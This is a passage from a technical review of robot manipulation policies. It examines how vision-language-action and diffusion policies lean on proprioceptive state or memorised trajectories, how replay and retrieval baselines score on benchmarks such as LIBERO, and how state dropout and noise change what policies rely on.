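However, blocked attention can be as unfamiliar to a network as a black image. On the long tasks, blocking attention between image and instruction tokens reduced π0.5's success rate from 93.5% to zero. When Shi and colleagues also blocked attention between the action tokens and all text, the success rate rose to 71.5%. Because the policy did better with less information, missing information cannot explain the drop to zero. More likely, processing the instruction tokens without the images produced signals that the action expert had never received before. Adding the second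 block did not produce a similar recovery in the other three groups of tasks. Shi and colleagues warn against equating failures from blocked attention with those that occur naturally when conditions change.

More attention to an input does not mean better use of it. Suh and colleagues increased the attention weights on π0.5's state tokens while the scene camera was black. Success fell from 25% to 15% when they multiplied the weights by about 2.7, and to zero when they multiplied them by about 55. They also trained a policy on black images, which succeeded 95% of the time. Adjusting the original policy's shares of attention to match that policy's raised success only from 22% to 27%. Copying that policy's vision-language backbone into the original raised success from 23% to 90%, so the important changes were in how the backbone processed its inputs.

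### Policies without any camera

A policy can also be trained on the state alone. In 2022, Hsu and colleagues did this on six simulated tasks adapted from the Meta-World benchmark, to check that the tasks required vision before comparing cameras. The agents received only the gripper's position and opening. None came close to 100% success, even with objects in the same range of positions as in training. In one task, the goal was equally likely to be to the left or right of the gripper, and the agent learned to go to the same side every time.

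These agents learned by trial and error from rewards. With behaviour cloning, a state-only policy could appear much better on recorded data than it is, because the position of the demonstrator's arm soon reveals the correct side. A state-only baseline therefore has to run closed loop. If it succeeds, the benchmark cannot show whether a policy with cameras uses them.

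## How far replaying a demonstration gets on benchmarks

A policy that receives only the state can still react to how the arm is moving. Playing back a recorded demonstration is an even simpler baseline because it takes no input during the task. If playback completes many of a benchmark's tasks, a policy that has memorised trajectories can also score well on that benchmark.

In open-loop replay, the robot chooses one recorded demonstration at the start and executes its actions to the end. In retrieval, it compares the current observation with the recorded ones every few steps and executes the actions that followed the closest match, so it can change course when something looks different. Only situations that require a movement no recording contains can show that a policy produces new actions.

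### Replay without feedback

In *DexArena*, Ping, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated benchmark of 30 short tasks for robots with multi-fingered hands. They replayed 4,112 successful human demonstrations, each from its own recorded starting state, and 3,222 of them (78%) succeeded again. The success rate ranged from 98% for opening and closing things to 65% for insertion and assembly.

Every object was exactly where it had been in the recording, so the robot had nothing to adapt to. Ping and colleagues attribute the failures to tiny differences in how the simulator computes contacts, which can add up. The 78% therefore measures how reproducible the recordings are and does not predict what a policy could score by replaying them, because the benchmark varies the starting positions between test episodes. With varied positions, the best of six learning methods averaged 61%, and none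 inserted a plug more than 16% of the time.

A fairer baseline replays a demonstration from a different episode. *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (Wang, 2026) tested this on LIBERO, and open-loop replay of the nearest demonstration succeeded in 70% of episodes. Wang's policy, HAVM, retrieves again every eight steps and adds a learned correction. It succeeded in 92.2% of episodes, and in 92.1% without the correction. Closed-loop control added 13 to 43 points over replay, about 22 on average.

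So feedback matters on LIBERO, but more than two-thirds of episodes do not require it, because the objects start in nearly the same positions each time. When Wang shifted every movable object by 3 cm in a random direction, HAVM's success fell to 80%, and with 6 cm shifts it fell to 54%. SmolVLA, a small VLA without an explicit memory, had a similar loss with the 6 cm shifts, falling from 79% to 36%. In another simulated task, one arm lifts a cube and hands it to the other. The demonstrations covered a 20 cm square of starting positions. Outside that square, HAVM succeeded at 2 of 338 positions and a trained ACT policy succeeded at 4.

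### Retrieving actions by matching the image

Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, built a retrieval policy that involves no policy training. It stores every second frame of 1,693 LIBERO demonstrations, about 137,000 in all, with the action chunk that followed each one. For a new observation $q$, it finds the $k$ closest entries, at most one per demonstration, and averages their chunks $\mathbf{a}_i$:

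$$\pi(q) = \sum_{i} \alpha_i\, \mathbf{a}_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{-d(q,i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-d(q,j)/\tau}}$$

Here $d(q,i)$ is the distance between the observation and entry $i$, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the closest entries dominate. If two equally close entries record gripper movements of 4 cm and 6 cm to the left, the policy moves the gripper 5 cm to the left. Averaging can therefore produce new actions, but only between the recorded ones.

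| Version of the retrieval policy | Success on LIBERO |
|---|---|
| Complete, averaging 13 entries | 91.7% |
| Closest entry only | 78.6% |
| Without the robot's state | 91.4% |
| Without the time step | 91.3% |
| Without the instruction | 64.6% |
| Tiny raw images (16 by 16 pixels) instead of image features | 57.2% |
| With a tenth of the demonstrations | 77.4% |

Averaging raised the score by 13 points, so copying the single closest recording does not account for the whole score. The state and the time step made no measurable difference. The camera images are evidently enough to find a suitable recording on LIBERO, so the benchmark is poorly suited to testing whether those two inputs help or harm.

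### Diffusion policies as lookup tables

A trained network might do something similar internally. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* that a diffusion policy trained on a small dataset finds the training image most similar to the current one and recalls the actions that went with it. They consider this useful because a few dozen demonstrations are too few to learn how actions should vary between them.

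They trained Diffusion Policy to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, one for each of 30 cup positions. To measure copying, they compared each predicted action sequence with the recorded ones:

$$S = 1 - \frac{s(\text{prediction},\ \text{closest recording})}{s(\text{closest recording},\ \text{second closest})}$$

where $s$ is the average distance between matching points of two sequences. Suppose the two closest recordings are 4 cm apart. A prediction halfway between them is 2 cm from each and scores 0.5, while one that strays only 2 mm from the closest scores 0.95.

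When the cup was between training positions, the tested policy's predictions closely matched one of the four nearest recordings, whereas a policy that had learned to interpolate should have scored well below 1. The tested policy still reproduced a training sequence when the experimenters added unfamiliar objects to the scene or replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

The test with animal pictures shows that the policy's output stays close to the training data even when an input makes no sense. It doesn't show that the policy ignores its cameras, because the wrist camera still gave a real view. The score also doesn't measure whether the policy recalled the right sequence. In two of seven tests with altered scenes or images, the policy picked the wrong recording.

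Wang found a similar pattern in the cube task. In 94% of 160 checks on new demonstrations, Diffusion Policy's predicted chunk was closer to some training chunk than the human's actual movement was. But as Wang notes, a network that merely smooths could give the same result. Human movements have quirks that a smoothed prediction lacks, so the prediction can be closer to the recordings without copying any of them. The same objection applies to a comparable measurement that Grachev and colleagues made on VLAs.

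He and colleagues tested the lookup account directly by building a lookup table. They trained an image encoder to recognise similar observations and had the robot execute the actions stored with the closest match. On the 30 training positions, this succeeded every time, as Diffusion Policy did, and took about 9 milliseconds per decision instead of 2.65 seconds. On the cube task, a two-armed handover, Wang's adaptation of the table succeeded 39.5% of the time, while Diffusion Policy reached 78.8% in a separate set of trials. With a better encoder, copying the closest chunk of actions succeeded 55% of the time on average, still well below Diffusion Policy. The lookup account therefore fits the small grasping task better than the handover, and He and colleagues themselves limit it to small datasets.

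Recalling actions and ignoring the scene are separate faults. In the table-height test by Zhao, Lu and colleagues, a policy could have succeeded by using the wrist image to choose a memorised displacement.

### Lining up with the object first

Replay can handle moved objects if the robot first positions itself relative to the object. Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, built a system, MT3, that does this deliberately:

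1. It isolates the target object in the image from a depth camera.
2. It retrieves a demonstration of the same skill on an object with a similar shape and pose.
3. It estimates how the object's pose differs from the demonstration and moves the gripper to the corresponding starting point.
4. It replays the recorded gripper velocities, measured in the gripper's own frame, without looking again.

A real robot using MT3 learned 1,000 tasks from one demonstration each and attempted each task twice, with the objects in new positions and rotated by up to 45 degrees. It succeeded in 78.25% of these trials and in 68% of trials on another 100 tasks with unfamiliar objects. In a smaller comparison, MT3 with three demonstrations per task did better than a behaviour-cloning policy with 50.

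Wiping, stirring, placing and grasping succeeded more than 80% of the time, because small errors in position rarely matter in these tasks. Plugs and small keys were harder because they need millimetre accuracy, and the replay cannot correct an error left over from the alignment. Tasks with a kettle could fail because its spout is small compared with its body, so the system sometimes judged the kettle to be facing the opposite way. Folding fabric often failed because the right movement depends on how the material responds.

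About two-thirds of the failures came from errors made before the replay began, in isolating the object, choosing the demonstration or estimating the pose. Another 29% came from the motion itself, mostly in tasks where the robot was already holding an object and held it differently than in the demonstration. MT3 cannot interpolate between demonstrations, and its gains levelled off as the number of demonstrations approached 50. The behaviour-cloning policy was still improving quickly at that point, so Dreczkowski and colleagues expect it to overtake MT3 with enough data.

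MT3 replays a demonstration blindly throughout the contact phase and still completes most everyday tasks. A high score on such tasks is good evidence that a robot can find the object, but weak evidence that it monitors what happens afterwards. Testing for monitoring requires interrupting the task, as Li and colleagues do by forcing drops in their false-completion tests.

### A small network on five benchmarks

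Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, asked how little a policy needs to reach a top score. Their test policy has about 90 million parameters and consists of a pretrained image encoder and a small action network. It has had no large-scale training on robot data. On LIBERO and CALVIN, it receives a learned code for each task instead of language instructions.

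| Benchmark | Probe | Best reported policy |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, spatial tasks | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO, object tasks | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO, goal tasks | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO, long tasks | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| CALVIN, new scene (tasks completed out of 5) | 3.24 | 4.78 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, clean scenes | 60.4% | 95.8% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX arm | 0.0% | 97.9% |

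The probe's LIBERO scores are somewhat inflated because Jiang and colleagues reported the best of several checkpoints, chosen by their scores on the test itself. The final checkpoints averaged 95.1%, compared with 97.6% for the chosen ones. Even so, a high LIBERO score does not require language understanding, a large model or broad robot experience.

The result is weaker evidence about shortcuts through the state, because on LIBERO the probe received images from both cameras as well as the proprioceptive state, and the researchers did not test which of these it relied on. The probe's success also does not show that larger policies with the same score lack wider abilities. Jiang and colleagues compare LIBERO to a written driving test that people can pass by memorising the answers, although some who pass are good drivers.

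The benchmark that came closest to rewarding memorisation was SimplerEnv, a simulated copy of real robot set-ups. Its test for the WidowX arm uses 24 fixed starting layouts per task and does not restrict the training data. Jiang and colleagues generated five demonstrations around each layout, moving the objects by no more than about 2.5 mm, and trained a separate 22-million-parameter policy for each of the four tasks. Together the policies succeeded in 91 of 96 trials, one fewer than X-VLA's reported result. X-VLA is about 40 times the size of each policy.

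### Moving the blocks within the training range

In CALVIN, the robot must carry out five instructions in a row. Coloured blocks start in varied positions in the training data but always in the same positions in the official test. Jiang and colleagues drew new block positions from the training range and kept everything else the same.

| Policy | Official positions | New positions | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
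| X-VLA | 4.17 | 3.14 | 25% |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 23% |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 1.87 | 21% |

Each score is the average number of tasks completed per sequence, over 1,000 sequences. The margins of error are below 0.14, so chance cannot explain the drops. X-VLA completed all five tasks in 71% of sequences with the official positions and 46% with the new ones.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the policies have become too closely fitted to the official test. They point out that the newer policies lost more, but all three lost nearly the same proportion of their original scores. The new positions may simply be harder, for instance because some blocks are close together or awkward to reach. Running a scripted expert on both sets of positions would help show whether they are. Either way, the official score overstates how well these policies handle the range of layouts they trained on.

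On LIBERO, drawing new starting states from the benchmark's generator changed three policies' success rates by less than one percentage point, so the policies had evidently not memorised the individual test layouts. But the generator's layouts are all much alike. Wang's 3 cm shifts took the objects outside that narrow range and did lower success.

### Changing the robot's starting pose

*LIBERO-Plus* changes LIBERO scenes in seven ways, including the lighting, the camera's viewpoint and the wording of the instruction. Most of these changes leave the demonstrated movement correct, so a policy that recalls trajectories can still succeed if it recognises the scene. A new starting pose can make the demonstrated movement incorrect. If the gripper starts 5 cm further to the left and the robot replays the same relative movements, it ends 5 cm to the left of the object.

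In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that changing the starting pose or camera viewpoint caused the largest drops in success rate. The table gives success rates for seven of the ten models they tested.

| Model | Original starting pose | Changed starting pose |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 6.6% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 24.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 37.2% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 50.3% |
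| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.1% |
| Nora | 87.9% | 41.1% |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 30.2% |

A new starting pose changes the images as well as the joint readings, as it did in Jung and Park's experiments, so the joint readings alone may not explain these failures. According to Fei and colleagues, OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA observe the scene only through the fixed camera, and they still lost between 47 and 72 points, so large losses can occur without a shortcut through the state. π0, which does receive the state, lost the most, at 88 points, but measuring how much the state contributed would require retraining the model without it.

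Other tests by Fei and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised movements. Several models handled extra objects on the table well but did much worse when the target had moved. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, the success rate fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

These scores date from 2025, and newer models do better on LIBERO-Plus overall. In November 2026, Grachev and colleagues ran nine public VLAs on 420 of its variants, 60 for each type of change. π0.5 succeeded in 85.5%, MolmoAct2 in 82.6% and GR00T N1.7 in 80.2%. Their retrieval policy succeeded in 82.4%, more than seven of the nine VLAs, so recorded movements are still adequate for most of the variants.

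An overall score can hide a weakness in one type of change. Variants with a changed starting pose make up 14.3% of the total, and π0.5 failed in 14.5% of all variants. It could therefore have failed every variant with a changed starting pose and almost none of the others. That is unlikely, but only separate results for each type of change can rule it out.

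## Dropping or noising the state during training

Training without the state removes the shortcut, but it also removes the readings that helped Suh and colleagues' policies hold on to objects when a camera went black. As a compromise, developers keep the state as an input but hide it in some training samples or add random noise to it. This makes the state unreliable during training, so the policy has to learn from the images as well.

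### Hiding the state in a share of samples

State dropout adds one step to behaviour cloning. For each training sample, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the chosen rate $p$, the program hides the state and leaves the images, the instruction and the correct action unchanged. The average loss is then

$$L = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\pi(o,s),a)\big] + p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\pi(o,\varnothing),a)\big]$$

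where $\ell$ is the error on one sample, $o$ stands for the images and instruction, $s$ for the state and $\varnothing$ for a missing state. The second term is the loss of a state-free policy. The state cannot lower it, so the vision part keeps receiving an error signal even after the state has explained nearly everything in the other samples.

Take the made-up example used earlier to explain gradients, where the correct action and the state input were both $z$ and the vision input was $0.1z$. If dropout replaces the state with zero, the loss becomes

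$$L = (1-p)(w_s + 0.1\,w_v - 1)^2 + p\,(0.1\,w_v - 1)^2$$

Both terms reach zero only when $w_s = 0$ and $w_v = 10$, so the policy ends up using vision alone, however small $p$ is. But it approaches this solution at about $p$ times the speed of a policy trained on vision alone, so it needs about four times as many steps when $p = 0.25$ and ten times as many when $p = 0.1$.

This linear policy must use the same vision weight whether or not the state is present, but a deep network can detect when the state is missing and use the images only then. When the state is present, the network can keep using the shortcut, which still predicts the demonstrations. Training with dropout therefore does not guarantee that the policy will rely on images when it also has the state, even though it has practiced acting from images alone.

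Dropout can also weaken reliance on the state without improving the use of vision. If the image encoder is frozen, the extra error signal changes only how later layers use its features. And when the state is dropped, the policy can only guess at anything the images don't show, such as whether fingers hidden from the camera are closed.

### Five dropout rates in SLA

*SLA* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains π0.5 further on a large collection of robot data, then on the tasks of a particular benchmark. In both stages, state dropout removes all of the state tokens from some samples. The training also includes spatial alignment, which pushes the model's image features toward those of a frozen 3D-perception network. The model receives absolute gripper poses and outputs relative ones, the same combination as the pen policy that failed at new table heights.

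To compare dropout rates, they fine-tuned the same pretrained model on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark with 50 two-armed tasks. They trained on 50 demonstrations per task, all in clean scenes, then ran each task 100 times in clean scenes and 100 times in randomised ones.

| Dropout rate in fine-tuning | Clean scenes | Randomised scenes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.5% | 20.7% | 38.1% |
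| 25% | 86.0% | 72.3% | 79.2% |
| 50% | 66.5% | 41.3% | 53.9% |
| 75% | 72.1% | 51.6% | 61.9% |
| 100% | 62.4% | 50.9% | 56.7% |

Success falls by 25 points between 25% and 50% dropout, recovers at 75%, then falls again. A simple trade-off, in which more dropout improves vision but reduces practice with the state, would produce a single peak. Lack of practice is unlikely to explain the dip at 50%, because fine-tuning used about 7.7 million samples (30,000 steps of 256) and half of them still contained the state.

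Luck in the test trials cannot explain the dip either, since each average comes from 10,000 trials and is accurate to about one point. Luck in training might explain it, but Li, Song and colleagues report one result per dropout rate and no repeated runs, so the variation between runs at the same rate is unknown. Their other experiments give a rough idea of its size: when they varied the amount of pretraining data and left out spatial alignment, success in randomised scenes stayed between 44% and 48% across four separately trained models. If runs at a fixed dropout rate vary that little, the 41-point gain from 0% to 25% is far too large to be chance, but the 5-point difference between 75% and 100% could be. The sweep is good evidence that some dropout beat none for this model, but much weaker evidence that 25% is the best rate, let alone the best rate for other models.

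The two end points are also hard to interpret. SLA normally turns dropout off at test time and supplies the state. If the 100% run was tested this way too, the policy received an input that had always been dropped during fine-tuning, and its 56.7% is weak evidence of how a true state-free policy would perform. The run without dropout did much worse than ordinary π0.5, which averaged 58.3% on the same benchmark without SLA's extra pretraining. Some of the apparent benefit of dropout may therefore come from an unusually poor baseline, perhaps because the model had adapted to dropout in pretraining.

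Dropout seems to have been of little use without spatial alignment. With all the pretraining data but no alignment in either stage, SLA succeeded in 48.2% of randomised scenes, barely more than ordinary π0.5 at 46.0%. That version presumably also used 25% dropout, because the complete model in the same comparison scored 72.3%, exactly the same as the 25% dropout run. A plausible explanation is that dropout made the policy depend on its image features, which were not good enough to help much without alignment.

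Tests with a changed starting pose, where relying on the arm's position should do the most damage, show no clear benefit. On those variants of LIBERO-Plus, SLA succeeded 73.8% of the time and π0.5 73.6%, while an earlier method with alignment only in fine-tuning reached 79.3%. π0.5 therefore does not fail completely on changed starting poses, which its high overall score on the benchmark could not establish alone. When a real robot had to take a watch from a table at a new height, SLA succeeded in 84% of 50 trials and π0.5 in 68% of 50, but that comparison tests the whole recipe.

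### Whether the effect outlasts the dropout

If dropout permanently changed what a policy relies on, developers could use it early and then train on complete inputs. *SCAP* (2026) analyses this possibility in a simplified linear model, with vision and language as the inputs instead of vision and state. Either input alone is enough to predict the action, but the weight on vision grows $g$ times as fast as the weight on language. Training stops when the two weights add up to 1. With $g = 3$ and both weights starting at zero, vision ends at 0.75 and language at 0.25. If pretraining with masked inputs has already raised the language weight to 0.8 and left vision at zero, training on complete inputs adds only 0.2 in total, so language ends at 0.85 and vision at 0.15.

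Using dropout only in pretraining may not be enough. SLA's run without dropout in fine-tuning had the lowest score, even though it started from a model pretrained with dropout. In SCAP's model, the later training leaves little error to correct, so the weights barely change. SLA's fine-tuning, however, introduced new tasks, and relying on the state could again have been the quickest way to reduce the error.

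### Hiding whichever input dominates

Hiding the state makes sense if the state is the input that the policy overuses. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, by Shikada, Osamura and colleagues, describes a method (TMD) that chooses the input to hide during training. At each training step, TMD does the following:

1. It calculates the share of attention that the action-producing network gives to each of three inputs, the images, the instruction and the state.
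2. It selects the input with the largest share.
3. At the next step, it sets all tokens of that input to zero in a random share of samples.

The share of samples rises from zero to 60% by step 60,000 of 300,000 and returns to zero over the last 60,000 steps. TMD also rewards an even spread of attention. If $p_m$ is the share that input $m$ receives, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda H, \qquad H = -\sum_m p_m \log p_m$$

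with $\lambda = 0.001$. Shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give $H = 0.64$, while three equal shares give the maximum of 1.10.

In this study, "state" means the arm's motor currents, which indicate force and contact. Under ordinary training, the policy relied mainly on vision, the opposite of the pen policy's imbalance. Shikada and colleagues compared TMD with ordinary training and with a control that hid a randomly chosen input and omitted the reward for even attention. They ran five trials per task on a two-armed robot. In a second test, they removed all camera images from a random 10% of calls to the policy. They left the random control out of this test because it had already done so badly.

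| Task | Ordinary | TMD | Random | Ordinary, images lost | TMD, images lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand up a bottle | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Close a zipper | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a zipper | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Fold a towel | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Throw away paper | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pull out a plug | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Total out of 30 | 14 | 15 | 4 | 2 | 15 |

TMD made the policy far more resistant to brief losses of vision without lowering its total when the cameras worked. Five trials are too few to judge single tasks, but the policy trained with TMD never closed the zipper in ten attempts. The robot could not grasp the pull tab. Shikada and colleagues suspect that suppressing vision may have harmed precise grasping, but they have not tested this.

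The poor result of random dropout does not show that targeting was the reason for TMD's success. At the full dropout rate, the random control hid the images in about 20% of samples, while TMD chose them in 51% of steps and so hid them in about 31%. The control failed more often even though it lost the images less often. However, it lost the instruction more often, in about 20% of samples instead of 3%, and it lacked TMD's reward for even attention. That reward had a large effect by itself, bringing the attention shares to 37% for images, 34% for state and 29% for language before any dropout began. A run with random dropout and the same reward would separate the effect of targeting from that of the reward.

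Attention is also a doubtful guide to which input to hide, because Suh and colleagues showed that changing attention shares does not necessarily change how well a policy uses its inputs. In the random control, the share for images had returned to 95% by the end of training.

### Adding noise to the readings

Adding noise makes the state less exact without removing it. Each training step replaces a reading $s$ with $s + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The demonstrated action stays the same. For example, if the gripper is 20 cm above the table and must descend 15 cm, the policy might receive a height of 23 cm in one pass and 18 cm in the next. The reading no longer determines the action exactly, so the policy can reduce its error by using the images.

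As in Malili's experiments, the policy should give a noisy reading less weight but still use it as a rough guide. This probably explains why noise only partly repaired the pen policy. More noise would make the policy rely on the reading less, but would sacrifice the precision that makes the state useful.

If the policy receives several past states with independent noise, it can partly undo the noise by averaging them. Averaging five readings of a stationary arm reduces 5 cm of noise to $5/\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ cm. Adding the same offset to all five would prevent this. The noise can also lose its effect if the policy is given the noise level. One experiment in *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) did this, adding noise to the images and the state in half of the training samples. At test time the inputs were clean, and the noise did not appear to have helped on a table-cleaning task. A policy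 that is given the noise level can learn to rely less on noisy inputs while still relying fully on clean ones, just as a policy trained with dropout can keep its shortcut for samples that include the state.

Physically disturbing the robot, unlike adding noise to its readings, changes the correct action. A gripper pushed 3 cm too high, for example, must descend 18 cm instead of 15, and the policy learns to recover from such errors. DART, an older method of this kind, disturbs the robot while an expert controls it and records the corrections. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) points out that this takes a lot of the expert's time. It estimates the policy's typical errors from recorded trajectories and generates disturbed states, with corrective actions, in an area of matching size around the expert's corrections. This teaches the policy to use accurate readings better, unlike noise on the readings,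 which teaches it to use them less.

### Noise scaled to the policy's own drift

In *Adapt Your Body*, Kuang, You and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to choose the amount of noise. They started from the observation that a policy reaches arm positions that no demonstration contains, so its state input becomes unfamiliar. According to the project page, this drift was larger in policies that received the state than in image-only policies.

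Their method trains a first policy, runs it on the robot and uses the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the states it reaches are from the demonstrated ones. It then trains a new policy with noise proportional to that distance. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. Suppose the demonstrations contain gripper heights of 10, 12 and 14 cm and the policy reaches 11, 14 and 17 cm. Matching them in order gives differences of 1, 2 and 3 cm, so the distance is their average, 2 cm.

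Kuang and colleagues add noise to both the demonstrated states and the states the policy encounters, to bring the two sets closer together. If the policy's readings are all 2 cm too high, adding the same noise to both sets leaves the average gap at 2 cm but makes the sets overlap more. If each set originally has a standard deviation of 1 cm, noise with a standard deviation of 2 cm raises it to $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.2$ cm, and the gap shrinks from 2 standard deviations to 0.9. The demonstrated readings then cover most of those the policy will encounter.

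The gap depends on where the experimenters run the first policy. If the table stays at its usual height, the measured drift may be only a few millimetres, and the resulting noise may be far too small for a table 10 cm higher. If the first policy fails because it cannot see the object, it would drift widely and lead to a lot of added noise, even though the state input did not cause the failure.

Kuang and colleagues reported that the method beat policies that used the full state, no state or random state dropout. Their tests included picking up objects and opening a locker with a real robot. But they withdrew the paper on 1 July 2025, one day after posting it, with the comment "Need further modification". Scaling the noise to the drift is reasonable, but the results should not count as evidence until they publish a revised version.

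### What released models do

In *RDT-1B*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy for two-armed robots and masked each input independently with a probability of 10%. If the three camera views, the instruction and the state count as five inputs, only $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of samples were complete. They said they were concerned that the policy would depend on the external camera, which shows more of the scene, and neglect the wrist cameras. They did not mention a shortcut through the state, and they did not test the policy without masking, so the paper does not show whether masking helped.

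NVIDIA's *A vision-language-action policy adapted on LIBERO Spatial* states that the default fine-tuning of GR00T N1.6 uses strong state dropout and random colour changes to make the policy rely on vision. This fine-tuning mainly trains the part that produces actions and the layers that connect it to the inputs, so dropout can teach the policy to make more use of the existing image features but does little to improve them.

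The state dropout rate varies greatly within the GR00T family. *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced GR00T-H, a version of GR00T N1.6 trained further on recordings from medical robots. By default, its settings never drop the state, but for 14 robot set-ups, most of them surgical, they drop it from every sample, which amounts to training without state.

Removing the state entirely can hurt performance when the cameras change, even if the image encoder seems to make the state redundant. The encoder in *Adapt3R* (2025) converts camera views into 3D points measured from the gripper. In simulated tests with the usual cameras, removing the state did no harm. After a large change in camera position, the three policies tested succeeded 40% to 57% of the time without the state and 76% to 84% with it. Partial dropout at least leaves the policy with a state input it has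 learned to use.

Suh and colleagues note that the released version of π0.5 for LIBERO omits the state, although the model can accept it. That version's LIBERO scores are therefore results for a state-free policy. Comparing it with π0 cannot isolate the effect of the state, because the two models also differ in pretraining.

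## What the joint state contributes when it is kept

State dropout and noise make sense only if the state is useful. Zhao, Chen and colleagues tested this by training six versions of π0.5 on the same data, one without the state and five that received it in different ways. All six output relative end-effector actions. The 45 single-stage tasks and 20 tasks with two or three stages come from RoboCasa365, a simulator with many different kitchens.

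### Five ways to feed in the state

One version keeps π0.5's standard design, which writes the state into the instruction as text, with each reading rounded to one of 256 levels. Two others turn the state into a single continuous token, which one places in the vision-language model and the other in the action expert. Of the two larger versions, one adds a separate network for the state with about 199 million parameters, and the other feeds the state into every layer of the action expert to rescale that layer's features.

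Each family of single-stage tasks had its own policies and 15 tasks, with 50 trials per task.

| How the state enters | Pick and place | Hinged or sliding parts | Knobs and switches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No state | 61.7% | 62.7% | 39.5% | 54.6% |
| Text in the instruction | 68.7% | 64.3% | 40.3% | 57.7% |
| Token in the vision-language model | 63.2% | 68.8% | 38.3% | 56.8% |
| Token in the action expert | 61.7% | 65.9% | 39.6% | 55.7% |
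| Separate state network | 61.6% | 68.5% | 42.8% | 57.6% |
| Rescaled action features | 64.3% | 68.2% | 40.3% | 57.6% |

Adding the joint state raised the average by 1.1 to 3.1 points across the five versions. Only the text version's gain has a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, at 0.2 to 6.1 points, and correcting for five comparisons would widen it to roughly −0.8 to 7.0. The interval also doesn't account for variation between training runs. All five gains are measured against the same three no-state policies, so if those happened to train badly, all five are overstated.

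The ranking changes with the kind of task. Text was the best format for pick and place but the worst of the five for hinged or sliding parts. The token in the vision-language model came first on hinged parts but did worse than the no-state policy on knobs and switches. With 750 trials per figure, differences of less than about five points could be due to chance, so the larger gains (5.5 to 7.0 points) are more trustworthy than the exact order. Text may also have had an advantage because π0.5 already uses that format. It also requires more computation. Its 66 or so tokens add about 282 billion operations to each call of the policy, compared with 4.3 billion for the single token in the vision-language model.

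### How much history helps

Zhao, Chen and colleagues then gave the policies between 1 and 96 successive states. Short histories helped on the single-stage tasks. Longer ones gave no further benefit and eventually hurt performance, most of all on knobs and switches when the history went into the vision-language model. The researchers suspect that old or redundant states interfere with precise movements. The same pattern could also arise if the policies copied recent motion, a problem already known from observation histories.

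The tests on the multi-stage tasks used the chosen length of eight frames, with 500 trials per policy. The policy without the joint state succeeded in 28.4% of its trials.

| State and point of entry | One frame | Eight frames |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper pose, action expert | 28.2% | 39.0% |
| Gripper pose, vision-language model | 34.4% | 33.8% |
| Gripper pose, separate network | 25.8% | 28.0% |
| Gripper pose, rescaled features | 27.8% | 32.2% |
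| Joint angles, action expert | 31.4% | 36.2% |
| Joint angles, vision-language model | 33.6% | 35.8% |

With a single frame of the gripper's pose, three of the four versions did slightly worse than the policy without the state. The largest gain from history was 10.8 points, in the action expert. A control policy given eight copies of the current state instead of a history reached 30.8%, so about 2.6 points of that gain came with the extra tokens and 8.2 with the real history.

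In a task where the robot has to put down two items and then close a cabinet, the history helped mainly with closing the cabinet. Over 50 matched episodes, the one-frame policy placed both items in 64% and went on to close the cabinet in 30%, while the eight-frame policy placed both in 68% and went on to close the cabinet in 56%. When the experimenters replaced the eight-frame policy's history with copies of the current state, its predicted actions changed about five times as much at the boundary between two stages as within a stage.

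Eight successive states are probably too few to show the robot placing the first item. They may show that the gripper has just let go and is moving away, which suggests that a stage has ended. Lu and colleagues found that the state harmed the policy most at transitions where the robot had to locate something. The arm's recent motion can indicate when to start the next stage, but not where the next target is. It could also mislead the policy after a failed grasp, but the experiment did not include forced failures.

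### Where the state should enter

From these results, Zhao, Chen and colleagues conclude that the vision-language model should receive a single state and the action expert a short history. The reason may be that a state in the vision-language model can change how the policy interprets the images before it produces any action. When that model received one frame of state, switching the state off redistributed about 17% of the attention from the language tokens to the image. A state in the action expert has no such effect, but adding history made it more useful. Its correction to the action pointed more closely towards the demonstrator's action, with the cosine rising from 0.08 for one frame to 0.27 for eight.

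The tests in *VLANeXt Family* also favoured the vision-language model as the entry point, and they support the first half of the rule. The second half is less certain because the two entry points differed by only 0.4 points with joint angles and eight frames, and most of the comparisons come from one training run per design.

### Two opposite results on LIBERO

On LIBERO, removing the state cost π0 very little in *AimBot*, while a smaller policy in *Let It Be Simple* collapsed without it.

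| LIBERO tasks | π0 with state | π0 without | Small policy with state | Small policy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 96.8% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 33.8% |
| Object | 98.8% | 96.4% | 99.6% | 18.2% |
| Goal | 95.8% | 94.8% | 96.8% | 44.0% |
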